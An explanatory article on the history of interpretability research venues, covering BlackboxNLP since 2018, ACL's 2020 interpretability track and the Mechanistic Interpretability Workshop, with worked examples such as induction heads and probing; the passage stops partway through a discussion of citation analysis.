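# Interpretability workshops and tracks at machine learning conferences, from BlackboxNLP to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

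## What are conference workshops and tracks, and what is interpretability research?

Interpretability research explains how a trained machine learning model produces its outputs, by studying its behaviour or its internal workings. Interpretability researchers have had their own meetings within the large conferences since 2018. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a short history of the field by two of its members, begins with BlackboxNLP, a workshop for people who study language models. It then covers the interpretability track that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) opened at its main conference in 2020. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (MI Workshop) came later, at the general machine learning conferences ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026.

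### How machine learning publishes

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, while most other sciences rely on journals. Three conferences cover the whole field: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, formerly NIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Researchers who work on language also publish at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and at Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP).

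The core of each is the main conference, the fully reviewed programme. For 2026, ICML asked for papers of up to eight pages, plus references and appendices, and had them reviewed double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Organisers may also reject a paper before review, for example because it breaks the format rules, which is called a desk rejection. At NeurIPS, authors read their reviews and reply to them, and the reviewers then discuss the paper. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of individual papers, make the decision together with senior area chairs. The language conferences separate reviewing from acceptance. Authors send a paper to a central reviewing service, described in ACL Rolling Review's *A centralized reviewing service for ACL conferences*, revise it if useful, and then commit the reviewed paper to a particular conference, which accepts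 or rejects it.

Most submissions are rejected. The encyclopedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*, a secondary source, reports that ICML accepted 3,260 of 12,107 submissions in 2025, or about 27%. Accepted papers are published in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, a permanent series.

These papers count most for jobs and promotion, though direct evidence for this is limited. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), an interview study, reported that conferences had become a place for companies to recruit, and several answers suggested that industry research had gained a legitimacy there that once belonged to universities. The study is ten years old, but the conferences' own rules suggest the same. ICML and NeurIPS both forbid authors to submit work that another conference or journal has already published, but make an exception for workshops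 that publish no proceedings.

A track, or subject area, is a standing category of the main conference to which authors assign their paper. ACL's 2020 track had the name "Interpretability and Analysis". ICML's list of topics for 2026 has no separate heading for interpretability and places it under "trustworthy machine learning", next to causality, fairness, privacy, robustness and safety. A paper in a track is a main-conference paper in every respect, with the same proceedings and the same prestige. What a track can change is the reviewing, because a category often has its own reviewers, who are more likely to know the topic. (Workshops also use the word "track" for their own submission categories, which carry none of this weight.)

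A workshop is a smaller meeting on one topic, usually lasting one day, that volunteers run alongside the conference. ICML describes its workshops as an "informal forum" for emerging questions and wants a significant part of the day left for posters and open discussion. It used the same description in 2024, the year of the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues name two purposes in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*: discussing work in progress and bringing together people with common interests "to form communities".

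A conference chooses its workshops from competing proposals rather than organising them itself. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette report 247 proposals for 44 places. A workshop series has to compete again every year. Zamzmi and colleagues say that belonging to a series neither helps nor hurts a proposal at NeurIPS, while ICML warns that a first or second edition has a better chance than a long-running one.

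Workshops also review papers, but more lightly than main conferences do. Actionable Interpretability, a workshop at ICML 2025, had double-blind review but no phase for authors to respond to reviewers. The standard for acceptance also tends to be lower. *Generative AI for Education (GAIED)* (2024) describes a workshop on AI in education that gave every paper at least three reviews and accepted 33 of 48 (69%). This is a single example from another topic, but it gives an idea of how acceptance rates differ.

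### Archival and non-archival papers

An archival paper appears in published proceedings. A non-archival paper is only presented, perhaps with a copy on the workshop's website, and its authors can publish it elsewhere. All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival. ACL workshops are traditionally archival, according to the *Submission Policy* of one of them, the MML Workshop, but some have added a non-archival option so that people can present work they have submitted elsewhere.

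BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2026 invites both archival and non-archival submissions. An archival submission reports finished, unpublished research in up to eight pages and goes through double-blind review. Accepted archival papers enter the ACL Anthology, the permanent online collection of language-processing papers, and their authors cannot publish them elsewhere. A non-archival submission is a two-page abstract that may describe unfinished work or a paper that has already appeared at another venue.

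Publishing at an archival workshop limits where else an author can submit the paper. Under the rule in TACL's *Self-declared archival workshops/tracks now considered archival* (2018), authors may not resubmit a paper from such a workshop to TACL, the ACL's journal. ACL Rolling Review will not consider a paper that is under review at another conference, and authors may not submit a paper elsewhere, including to archival workshops, while ACL Rolling Review is reviewing it. In return, the workshop paper counts as a publication and can be cited like any conference paper. For example, *Mechanistic?* was a BlackboxNLP paper, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites it by its place in the proceedings of the seventh workshop.

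A non-archival workshop requires much less of authors. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited unpublished work, papers under review at NeurIPS and papers already accepted to ICML's main conference. A student who finished a study in March 2026 would have missed ICML's main deadline of 28 January, but could submit to the workshop by 8 May, get an answer on 12 June and, if accepted, present the work in Seoul in July, in the same week as the main conference. The same paper could be under review at NeurIPS in the meantime. NeurIPS tells reviewers who recognise a submission from a workshop that this is allowed, and asks them not to mention it in the review. The student would need the fare to Seoul and some days to prepare, and could still publish the paper later.

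A high number of submissions to a non-archival workshop indicates interest, but authors give up little by submitting. A workshop paper that later appears at a main conference isn't necessarily a success of the workshop, since its authors may have submitted it to both at once, or the main conference may have accepted it first.

### Interpretability through one example

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Training improves these predictions by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. Because people don't write the rules the model uses, no one fully understands how it works.

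Suppose a model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain predictions of this kind by a pair of attention heads. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another, and transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have many of them arranged in layers. The two heads work like this:

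1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position a note of the token just before it. Each "B" in the string now carries the information "an A came before me".
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head proper, works at the final "A". It looks for positions whose note matches the present token, and so it finds the earlier "B"s.
3. It copies what it finds there, which raises the probability of "B" as the next token.

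The second head uses the first head's output, so models with a single layer do not have induction heads. The rule applies whatever A and B are. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the same heads favour "sat on the mat". To rule out recall of common word pairs, Olsson and colleagues defined the heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where such recall does not help.

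They also ran more than 50,000 ablations across 34 transformers, each time disabling a head to see what changed. They rate their evidence for small models built only from attention heads as strong and causal. They also hypothesized, more broadly, that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better as it sees more of a text, and they rate the evidence for this in large models as medium and correlational.

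Researchers could also study the same behaviour by feeding the model thousands of repeating strings and recording how often it continues them correctly, without looking inside it. Or they could train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) to see whether the probe can identify the previous token. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though not that the model uses it. Both approaches would be interpretability research, but people disagree about whether they would be *mechanistic* interpretability.

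### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability" (MI). The **narrow technical** sense covers research that explains a network through causal mechanisms among its internal parts. The **broad technical** sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations. The **narrow cultural** sense covers any research by the MI community, the people who entered interpretability through the circuits work begun at OpenAI and Anthropic or through AI-safety circles. The **broad cultural** sense covers all interpretability research on AI, especially language models.

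Applied to the three ways of studying "ABABA", the four senses give different answers:

| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the two heads and disabling them | Yes | Yes | Depends on the authors | Yes |
| Training a probe on the activations | No | Yes | Depends on the authors | Yes |
| Recording inputs and outputs only | No | No | Depends on the authors | Yes |

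In the third column, Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by their lead authors' networks and background rather than by method, so two identical probing studies could be classed differently. They give the example of Neel Nanda, a leading MI researcher, who in his 2022 guide to the field classed a technique called activation patching as mechanistic, but classed the paper he credited it to as not mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe have both published in the older NLP interpretability community, which studies language models mainly through ACL's venues, and *Mechanistic?* is partly a defence of that community. Their four definitions do not depend on their ties to it, though some of their judgements about who ignored whom may.

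Some researchers want a stricter technical meaning, and one proposal requires an explanation to cover the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the induction head would not meet this standard, because one would also have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating two-token pattern and how attending to the right place leads it to predict "B". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also calls for end-to-end causal explanations, and adds that they must be falsifiable.

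The workshops, by contrast, have taken a broad approach. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS welcomed any paper that advances "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". That is close to the broad technical sense of "mechanistic interpretability", and a good probing study would qualify. BlackboxNLP's 2026 call lists mechanistic interpretability as one of sixteen topics.

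These definitions affect who counts as a newcomer. A researcher who had published at BlackboxNLP since 2018 and first attended the MI Workshop in 2024 would be an outsider won over by the workshop in the narrow cultural sense. In the broad cultural sense, she would have been doing mechanistic interpretability all along. Neither sense would make her a mainstream researcher, if that means someone whose earlier work and usual venues lie outside interpretability. Her attendance would be evidence that two interpretability communities are mixing, and she should not be counted among people drawn in from the rest of machine learning.

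### Three accounts of what the workshops did

One account is that the workshops drew mainstream researchers into interpretability. If so, some people with a record in other fields, such as optimisation or computer vision, should have published their first interpretability paper at a workshop. The evidence would be stronger if they went on to write a second. Attendance is weaker evidence than authorship, because anyone already at the conference can drop in for an hour.

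Another account is that the workshops gave the subfield legitimacy, so that people outside it came to accept the topic as normal research. If so, main-conference acceptance, tracks, academic posts and funding should follow the workshops. *Strengthening Subcommunities* (2022) recommends that conferences use workshops to incubate a growing subfield and then write the subject into the main call for papers. But ICML judges a workshop proposal partly on how its theme connects to papers that ICML already publishes, so a topic needs some standing before it gets a workshop. For this account to hold, acceptance has to rise faster after the workshops than it was already rising.

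The third account is that the workshops mainly gathered people who were already committed. If so, the same names should recur each year among authors, speakers and organisers, and there should be little uptake outside that group. Under the 2026 NeurIPS guidance, a recurring workshop should include organisers who have not run it before, and organisers and their students cannot submit papers to it. Such rules can distort this evidence too, because they bring in some new names and remove some familiar ones from the author list even if the community has not changed.

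The accounts are compatible. A workshop could bring back the same hundred people every year, add fifty from elsewhere, and make the topic easier to publish for all of them.

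## How did BlackboxNLP begin, and how has it developed since 2018?

BlackboxNLP first took place on 1 November 2018 in Brussels, as a workshop at EMNLP. Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University organised it with Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg University. Neural networks had made language systems much more accurate over the preceding few years, but researchers understood the new systems less well than the old ones. The organisers wanted to bring together people who were trying to study the inner workings of neural networks, using ideas from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience.

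Most of the evidence about the first edition comes from its organisers. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, report 75 submissions and say that more than 600 EMNLP attendees signed up for the workshop. Their preface to the BlackboxNLP (2018) proceedings gives 76 submissions, which was more than they had expected. The figure of 600 counts sign-ups, not attendance, and those people were attending EMNLP anyway. It is decent evidence that many people in language processing were curious about interpretability in 2018. It doesn't show whether the workshop drew in mainstream researchers, because the organisers don't say how many of those who signed up had never worked on the topic.

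Alishahi and colleagues also didn't consider the subject established. They wrote that it needed more rigorous quantitative evaluation to "become accepted as part of mainstream NLP". This is a useful starting point for the argument that workshops gave the subfield legitimacy, because the organisers had good reason to promote a successful first workshop and still described acceptance as a future goal.

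### The work people brought in 2018

Alishahi and colleagues describe four main kinds of work. In one, researchers changed the input to a network and measured how its performance changed. For example, Søgaard and colleagues removed the punctuation from sentences and tested parsers, programs that work out grammatical structure. Performance dropped more for neural parsers than for the previous generation. Other researchers wrote sentences to test particular abilities. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, appeared at the workshop as a short abstract and included a diagnostic set of examples labelled by hand for linguistic phenomena.

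Other researchers tried to decode information from a network's internal representations, usually with a probe. Alishahi and colleagues list four names that people then used for this method (auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding), which suggests how unsettled the subfield was.

Some researchers instead tried to build networks that would be easier to explain. Stahlberg and colleagues trained a translation system to produce, together with each translation, a record of which source words the translated words corresponded to. Hao and colleagues studied networks with a stack, a simple external memory whose use a researcher can watch directly. They found that the network made little use of the stack when it was controlled by an LSTM, a network with a good memory of its own, so the stack didn't help much in explaining what the network did.

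The remaining kind of work used simplified or artificial languages, where the researcher knows the exact rules. Two groups trained networks on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, so that "([])" is correct and "([)]" is not. The networks did well on short strings but badly on strings longer than those in their training data, which suggests that they had learned an approximation of the rule. Alishahi and colleagues think a network's failure on this kind of test is more informative than its success. A network that can't learn a pattern from plenty of clean artificial data probably won't learn it from ordinary text, but one that can may still miss it there, because the sentences that separate the right rule from a wrong one can be rare.

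### The best paper, step by step

Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper award in 2018 for a study of subject-verb agreement. Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A language model that reads from left to right has to predict "are" and not "is", although the word just before the verb's noun phrase ends, "cabinet", is singular. It has to carry the information that the subject is plural past a distracting noun. The models in the study were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and pass a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each word to the next. The study went roughly as follows:

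1. Run the model on sentences and save its hidden states.
2. Train a classifier to tell from a hidden state whether the subject is singular or plural. By applying it at different words and in different parts of the network, one can see when and where the model holds this information.
3. Where the classifier gets the number wrong, push the hidden state slightly in the direction that would make the classifier right, and let the model carry on from there.

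The push is easy to write down for the simplest kind of classifier. Let h be the hidden state and let w be the classifier's weights, a direction along which plural subjects score higher than singular ones. The classifier turns the score into a probability p that the subject is plural. Let y be 1 if the subject really is plural and 0 if it is singular. A small correction of size η then gives

h_new = h + η(y − p)w

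If the subject is plural and the classifier gives this a probability of only 0.3, the hidden state moves by 0.7η along w, towards "plural". If the probability were 0.95, the state would hardly move.

According to Alishahi and colleagues, this intervention also made the model better at its actual task, predicting words. That is a stronger finding than a successful probe, because the predictions changed when the researchers changed the information, so the model must have been using something along that direction. It doesn't show that the model is good at working out the subject's number, because the researchers supplied the right answer. The work is close to what people now call mechanistic interpretability in the narrow technical sense, and BlackboxNLP gave it a prize six years before the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop.

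Another result from 2018 was less encouraging for probes. Zhang and Bowman trained classifiers to predict grammatical categories, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of several networks. Language models did best overall, but the classifiers were also quite accurate on untrained networks with random weights. Their explanation was that a random network's hidden states still carry the identity of nearby words, and a classifier can learn to predict the category from those words. If so, the classifier has learned the grammar itself rather than read it from the network. Alishahi and colleagues concluded more generally that the field had no agreed way to tell a good explanation from one that merely looks right. People tended to check explanations against their own intuitions, but a model may have reached a sensible decision for reasons no human would think of.

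### Nine editions

BlackboxNLP has met every year since 2018. The figures below come from its 2018, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2025 proceedings. The full papers are the archival ones.

| Year | Conference and place | Submissions | Full papers | Extended abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EMNLP, Brussels | 75 or 76 | 33 | 23 |
| 2019 | ACL, Florence | not stated | 29 | 16 |
| 2020 | EMNLP, online | not stated | 31 | 9 |
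| 2021 | EMNLP, Punta Cana and online | not stated | 43 | 8 |
| 2022 | EMNLP, Abu Dhabi and online | missing | missing | missing |
| 2023 | EMNLP, Singapore | missing | missing | missing |
| 2024 | EMNLP, Miami | missing | missing | missing |
| 2025 | EMNLP, Suzhou | 99 | 28 | 26 |
| 2026 | EMNLP, Budapest (28 October) | still to come | still to come | still to come |

The table's 2018 split comes from counting entries in the table of contents. The organisers announced 29 full papers for 2019, but the contents list 28. The 2020 figure leaves out one software demonstration, and the 2021 figure includes two papers that came through ACL Rolling Review. In 2025 the workshop also accepted three papers from a shared task, a kind of competition. "Not stated" means that the organisers gave no total of submissions in their preface, while "missing" means that the table lacks a figure that may have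 been published.

Submissions rose from 75 in 2018 to 99 in 2025, the two years with firm totals. That is an increase of 32%, or about 4% a year. The workshop accepted almost the same number of contributions in both years, 56 in 2018 and 57 in 2025, counting full papers, abstracts and shared-task papers together. The acceptance rate therefore fell from about 74% to 58%.

Submission numbers for the years in between are mostly guesswork. The software demonstration in the 2020 proceedings has the submission number 70. If the organisers numbered submissions in order, this suggests they received about 70 or somewhat more. In 2021 the workshop accepted 51 full papers and abstracts. If its acceptance rate was between those of 2018 and 2025, it received between about 70 and 90 submissions. Both estimates fit a slow rise, but also a later peak and a decline before 2025.

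Interpretability as a whole grew much faster than 4% a year. In 2018 ACL had no interpretability track and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop did not exist, and by 2025 the subfield had both. Counting interpretability papers the same way in both years would give better evidence, but BlackboxNLP's share of the subfield almost certainly shrank.

The number of accepted papers probably stayed the same because a one-day meeting can only take so many talks and posters, so it doesn't show that interest in the workshop's subject had stalled. Part of the reason submissions didn't rise further may be that authors had somewhere better to send their work. In 2018, having reviewers who knew the topic was worth giving up the right to publish an archival paper elsewhere, but this became less worthwhile after ACL opened its interpretability track in 2020. In 2025, BlackboxNLP also did not allow authors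 to submit a paper to the workshop and to EMNLP at the same time.

There is some direct evidence that the work was reaching the main conferences. In 2021 the workshop gave poster space to eleven papers from Findings, the series in which the ACL conferences publish sound papers that were not accepted for the main programme. The researchers had already published this work through a main conference and came to BlackboxNLP to show it to people interested in the topic.

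Slow growth would thus be about equally likely if the workshop mainly gathered the same committed group each year or if the topic became respectable enough for its best papers to go elsewhere. It would be less likely if BlackboxNLP kept drawing large numbers of newcomers into interpretability, unless most of them then published at other venues.

### The people who run it

Many of the people who have run BlackboxNLP took part in it first. Yonatan Belinkov reviewed papers for the first edition, joined the organisers for the second, and is still an organiser for the 2026 edition. Mario Giulianelli was lead author of the 2018 best paper and an organiser in 2021. Martin Tutek presented a paper in 2018 and is an organiser in 2026. Verna Dankers co-wrote a paper in 2019 and gave an invited talk in 2025. The three founders had all left the organising team by 2021.

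Saphra and Wiegreffe co-edited the BlackboxNLP (2022) proceedings, so their history *Mechanistic?* describes a community whose main workshop they had helped run.

This pattern supports the third account, that the workshops gathered people who were already committed, but only modestly. Most academic workshops recruit their organisers from among their participants, and we can't infer much about who attends from a stable team of organisers.

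### From recurrent networks to large language models

The titles of the full papers give a rough picture of what people studied. In 2018, eight of the 33 name recurrent networks or LSTMs, the most common type of recurrent network at the time, and only one names the transformer. Much of this work asked what the networks knew about syntax. Ravfogel and colleagues tested verb agreement in Basque and found much lower accuracy than earlier studies had found in English, while Jumelet and Hupkes asked whether a network knows that "any" fits in "I did not eat any cookies" but not in "I ate any cookies". (It did, though less reliably as the distance between "not" and "any" grew.)

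Next came BERT, a Google transformer that reads a whole sentence at once and learns by filling in missing words. Its name, or a pun on it, appears in two of the 28 titles in 2019, eight of the 32 in 2020, and eight of the 43 in 2021. Researchers often studied the same questions about syntax and word meaning as before, now in BERT. They also argued about methods. In a 2020 paper, Bastings and Filippova asked why people used a model's attention weights as an explanation when they had methods designed to measure the importance of each input word.

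By 2025, none of the 28 titles mentioned recurrent networks, and 13 mentioned large language models (LLMs). Sparse autoencoders and steering, both rare in the early years, had also become common. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. They hope that each feature stands for a single recognisable thing. Steering means altering a model's activations while it runs to change what it writes.

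One of the papers accepted at BlackboxNLP in 2025 combines the two. Frikha and colleagues wanted to stop language models from leaking personal information they had memorised. They used probes to find the layers where this information was easiest to read off, then trained a sparse autoencoder there to isolate the related features. Finally, they switched these features off or steered the model away from them. In tests on two models trained further on emails from Enron, the rate at which the models leaked email addresses fell from 5.15% to zero, while the models kept over 99.4% of their usefulness on other tasks. These results are self-reported and cover one dataset and two fairly small models.

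Another 2025 paper continued the old agenda with a question that linguists at the 2018 workshop would have recognised. In a sentence such as "She saw the man with the telescope", the last three words can describe the seeing or the man. Arnold and Gröbner studied how Gemma-2, Google's language model, selects between the two readings when it generates such phrases. Its output strongly favoured the reading in which the phrase describes the action. By changing the strength of a single attention head, they brought the two readings to 33% and 36%. Their method is related to the way Giulianelli and colleagues altered hidden states.

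The topics changed less than the vocabulary. Probing continued, as did purely behavioural tests, such as a 2025 study of whether language models notice when a plural pronoun is ambiguous. The sparse features also had forerunners in a 2018 paper on sparse sentence representations and a 2021 paper on sparse word representations. Attempts to build more explainable networks seem to have faded. The organisers still list this as a topic, but no full paper in 2025 has a title that suggests it, probably because few academics can train a competitive language model from scratch, so they study existing ones.

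The subject changed along with the models that language processing researchers were using. This doesn't necessarily mean that new people had arrived, since someone who probed LSTMs in 2018 could easily be steering an LLM in 2025.

### The 2025 shared task

In a shared task, the organisers set a common problem with common data, and teams compete to solve it. Alishahi and colleagues had hoped for something like this after the first workshop, because without it nobody could say whether one method of analysis was better than another. A first attempt in 2020, called a "shared interpretation mission", led to only one paper in that year's proceedings, which described a software library for analysing activations.

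The 2025 shared task used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) and called for methods that find circuits and causal variables inside a language model.

A circuit is the set of components, and connections between them, that produce a particular behaviour, such as continuing "ABABA" with "B". A method for finding circuits has to pick out the important connections from the many in the model. In this example, a good method should pick the connection from the head that records the previous token to the induction head that uses this information. Researchers test a circuit by disabling all the other connections and checking whether the model still behaves as before. If it does, they call the circuit faithful. The entire model would pass trivially, so the test is only informative when the circuit is small.

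A causal variable is information the model is supposed to compute on the way to its answer, for example "the token before this one was A". Here the method has to locate the part of the activations that holds this information. The usual test is to replace that part with the corresponding part from a different text. If the location is right, the model's output should change exactly as if only that fact had been different.

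The proceedings include papers by three competing teams, all about circuits. Nikankin and colleagues worked on a better way to select connections, Brunello and colleagues on isolating the effects of whole paths through the network, and Mondorf and colleagues on combining several existing methods. Other teams may have competed without publishing. The organisers also held a round table on the task at the workshop and wrote up the findings.

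Even if a few more teams took part, this was a small competition, and several participants already had ties to the workshop. Nikankin's co-authors include two of its organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov. Mondorf's include Hinrich Schütze, who co-wrote two contributions to the 2018 workshop, and Barbara Plank, who was on its programme committee. The shared task gave the subfield a common standard for comparison, which the founders had wanted, but the published papers don't suggest that it brought in many people from outside.

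### Checking old results in 2026

The ninth edition, in Budapest, has a special track for papers that repeat established interpretability results. In the call for BlackboxNLP (2026), the organisers ask authors to use proper controls, report effect sizes, and test the results on models and datasets that the original study did not cover. They justify this by citing recent work that suggests popular methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Zhang and Bowman had reported a similar problem with probes at the first workshop.

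This may partly be a sign that the subfield made little progress on its central problem in eight years, but a track for replications also needs well-known results to replicate, which the subfield didn't have in 2018. The organisers add that replications are hard to publish, and this is a good reason for a workshop to take them on.

The reading list for the accompanying BlackboxNLP reproducibility challenge also shows how much the two interpretability communities had come to read each other's work. It includes conference papers and posts from LessWrong, an online forum where many AI-safety researchers publish. One of the posts is about the errors that sparse autoencoders make. The list also includes a paper on the internal "world models" of neural networks by the MI researcher Neel Nanda and his co-authors. They had published it at BlackboxNLP in 2023, when the workshop also held a panel on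 mechanistic interpretability, a year before the MI community had its own workshop at ICML.

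## How did interpretability become a track at the main language-processing conferences?

The Association for Computational Linguistics opened its interpretability track at ACL 2020, held online that July. BlackboxNLP had met twice by then. The track was one of four that the programme chairs, Joyce Chai, Natalie Schluter and Joel Tetreault, added that year, bringing the number of topics to 25. The other three were ethics, theory and formalism, and a special theme for papers that took stock of the field.

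The chairs gave their reason in one sentence in the front matter of the proceedings, writing that as researchers pushed for better performance, "understanding behaviors of state-of-the-art models becomes critical" (ACL, 2020). They had given the same reason a few months earlier in ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020). After the conference, Chai, Schluter and Tetreault (2020) repeated it in *ACL2020 Program Co-Chairs Report* and described at length how they had organised the reviewing, but they did not mention BlackboxNLP.

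### Did BlackboxNLP lead to the track?

The dates are consistent with the workshop having led to the track. The deadline for ACL 2020 was 9 December 2019, so the chairs must have settled on the new track before then, about a year after the first workshop. But a lot else happened in language processing that year that could also have prompted the track.

The main rival explanation is that both the workshop and the track followed the spread of transformers, and of BERT in particular. The chairs' own reason fits this well, since they wrote about the models and not about a community that wanted a venue. In notes on ACL 2020 that TOPBOTS published, one writer described a recurring cycle in the field. Someone introduces a new architecture, others improve it or apply it to various tasks, and then come papers that analyse its weaknesses, followed by new datasets. The writer placed the field between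 the second and third stages in 2020. If that is right, a wave of analysis papers was due with or without a workshop. (These are one person's impressions, and the writer admitted as much.)

However, transformers can't explain the first workshop, where paper titles mentioned recurrent networks far more often. The rival explanation works better if it covers neural networks of all kinds, which had become accurate faster than anyone could explain them. The workshop's founders gave roughly this reason in 2018, and the chairs gave roughly the same one for the track. BERT then gave many people the same model to analyse.

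The chairs also had a practical reason to add tracks. Submissions to ACL had more than doubled in two years, from 1,544 to 3,429, and some tracks had grown to the size of a conference. The chairs also didn't insist on evidence of demand. They opened the theory track because the subject had had little presence at earlier ACL conferences, and the track received 12 submissions. So they probably didn't need a successful workshop to persuade them to open a track for interpretability.

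The evidence that the workshop led to the track is mostly circumstantial. ACL had hosted BlackboxNLP a few months before the deadline, so the chairs very likely knew about it. Yonatan Belinkov, a workshop organiser, also co-presented an ACL 2020 tutorial, *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP* (Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick, 2020). By 2025 he and Afra Alishahi, one of the workshop's founders, were senior area chairs at ACL. These roles show that people from the workshop had a place in the main conference, but not that any of them asked for the track.

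BlackboxNLP probably made it easier for ACL to open the track, because it had shown that there was enough work on the topic to fill a programme and enough people to review it. But ACL would probably have opened such a track within a few years anyway. A statement from one of the three chairs would be better evidence than any given here.

### The first year

The new track received 95 submissions and accepted 29 (30.5%), according to ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020). It ranked around the middle of the conference's tracks by number of submissions, and the largest track, machine learning for NLP, had 296.

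The acceptance rate for the whole conference was 22.7%, but that figure counts 341 papers that the chairs rejected without review or the authors withdrew, which the table of tracks lists in a separate row. Without them the overall rate is 25.2%. At that rate the new track would have accepted 24 of its 95 submissions, five fewer than it did. With so few submissions, the gap could easily be chance (the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points). Still, the figures count against the idea that interpretability papers had a harder time than others once they had their own track.

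The 29 papers were 3.7% of the conference. Still, *ACL2020 highlights* (2020), a blog post about the conference, called interpretability a headline topic, with many papers analysing neural "black boxes". That may just reflect the blogger's interests. Other tracks may also have included a good deal of analysis, since a study of what BERT knows about syntax could reasonably go under syntax, machine learning or interpretability. In that case, the conference published more of this work than the size of the track suggests.

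### What a track changes for an author

A researcher who finished a probing study in autumn 2019 could send it to BlackboxNLP, where the reviewers would be familiar with probing. Full papers there were already archival, according to the workshop's 2020 call for papers. The interpretability track gave such studies the added status of a main-conference paper.

She could also have tried for that status before 2020 by submitting to a track such as machine learning or semantics. The risk was that a reviewer who mostly read papers about better translation systems might look for an improvement in accuracy, which a probing study doesn't offer. A specialist reviewer would be more likely to ask whether the probe had learned the task by itself, which could also hurt her chances if she had left out the controls.

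The benefit depended on the paper reaching suitable reviewers. In 2020 each track had one or two senior area chairs, who picked the area chairs under them. A new algorithm proposed reviewers for each paper, and the senior area chairs corrected its choices by hand, with more effort in some tracks than in others. Chai and her co-chairs found that many authors had chosen the wrong track, and they moved 500 to 600 papers, around one in six, to tracks with more suitable reviewers. They found this so laborious that they floated the "more radical suggestion" of abolishing tracks and matching papers with reviewers from the whole conference.

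That hasn't happened, though the area's name has changed. EMNLP 2025's *Call for Main Conference Papers* lists it as "Interpretability, Model Editing, Transparency, and Explainability".

The workshop has continued alongside the track. For its 2026 edition, BlackboxNLP set a deadline of 28 August for papers that already had reviews from ACL Rolling Review, six weeks after the deadline for direct submissions. Authors who had hoped for a main conference can therefore submit to the workshop with the same reviews.

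### Growth since 2020

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted 90 interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and EMNLP in 2020 and 160 in 2023. This 77.8% rise was the fastest of any track that existed in both years. Part of it may come from a change in track labels. They counted all of EMNLP 2023's "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" track as interpretability, although some of those papers were presumably about building language models rather than explaining them.

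For later years, the programme chairs' messages give figures overall and for a special theme, but not for the regular interpretability area. The ACL 2026 theme was "Explainability of NLP Models", so its figures give some indication of interest.

| Conference | Papers | Submissions | Accepted to main conference | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2020 | Interpretability track | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| ACL 2020 | All, without desk rejections and withdrawals | 3,088 | 779 | 25.2% |
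| ACL 2025 | All | 8,360 | 1,699 | 20.3% |
| EMNLP 2025 | All | 8,174 | 1,811 | 22.2% |
| ACL 2026 | All | 12,148 | 2,296 | 18.9% |
| ACL 2026 | Explainability theme | 124 | 29 | 23.4% |

The rates from 2025 onwards still count desk rejections or withdrawn papers, at least at EMNLP, so the fall since 2020 is smaller than it looks.

Another 27 papers on the theme went into Findings, according to ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2026). Explainability did not attract an unusual number of submissions. ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2025) reported 128 submissions on the 2025 theme, generalisation, and total submissions rose by 45% between the two years. However, interpretability researchers had less need of a theme, because they could submit to a regular area every year.

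The choice of theme is perhaps more informative than the numbers. In 2020 the chairs wanted people to understand the behaviour of the best models. The 2026 chairs wrote about trust, fairness and responsible use in medicine, finance and law. They also asked for work on "knobs" among a model's internal activations that control behaviour such as declining to answer an unanswerable question. This is close to what the MI community calls steering. ACL 2025 had already held a panel on interpretability and model analysis, one of five that year. By then the organisers of the main conference were promoting the subject themselves.

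### Who cites interpretability papers?

Mosbach and colleagues set out to test whether only interpretability researchers were reading the growing track's papers. They were responding to the criticism that interpretability offers few actionable insights and so has little effect on how people build language models.

They used a broad definition that covers any paper that aims to deepen understanding of how language-processing systems behave or work internally. It includes studies of robustness and of how models change during training, so much of what they counted is not mechanistic interpretability in either technical sense.

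They started with 9,248 papers from ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, of which 477 were in the interpretability track. They then used Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, to add every paper that these cited or that cited them. The resulting graph had 185,384 papers connected by 786,376 citations. Most of the papers had not appeared at ACL or EMNLP and had no track, so a classifier predicted one from the title and abstract.

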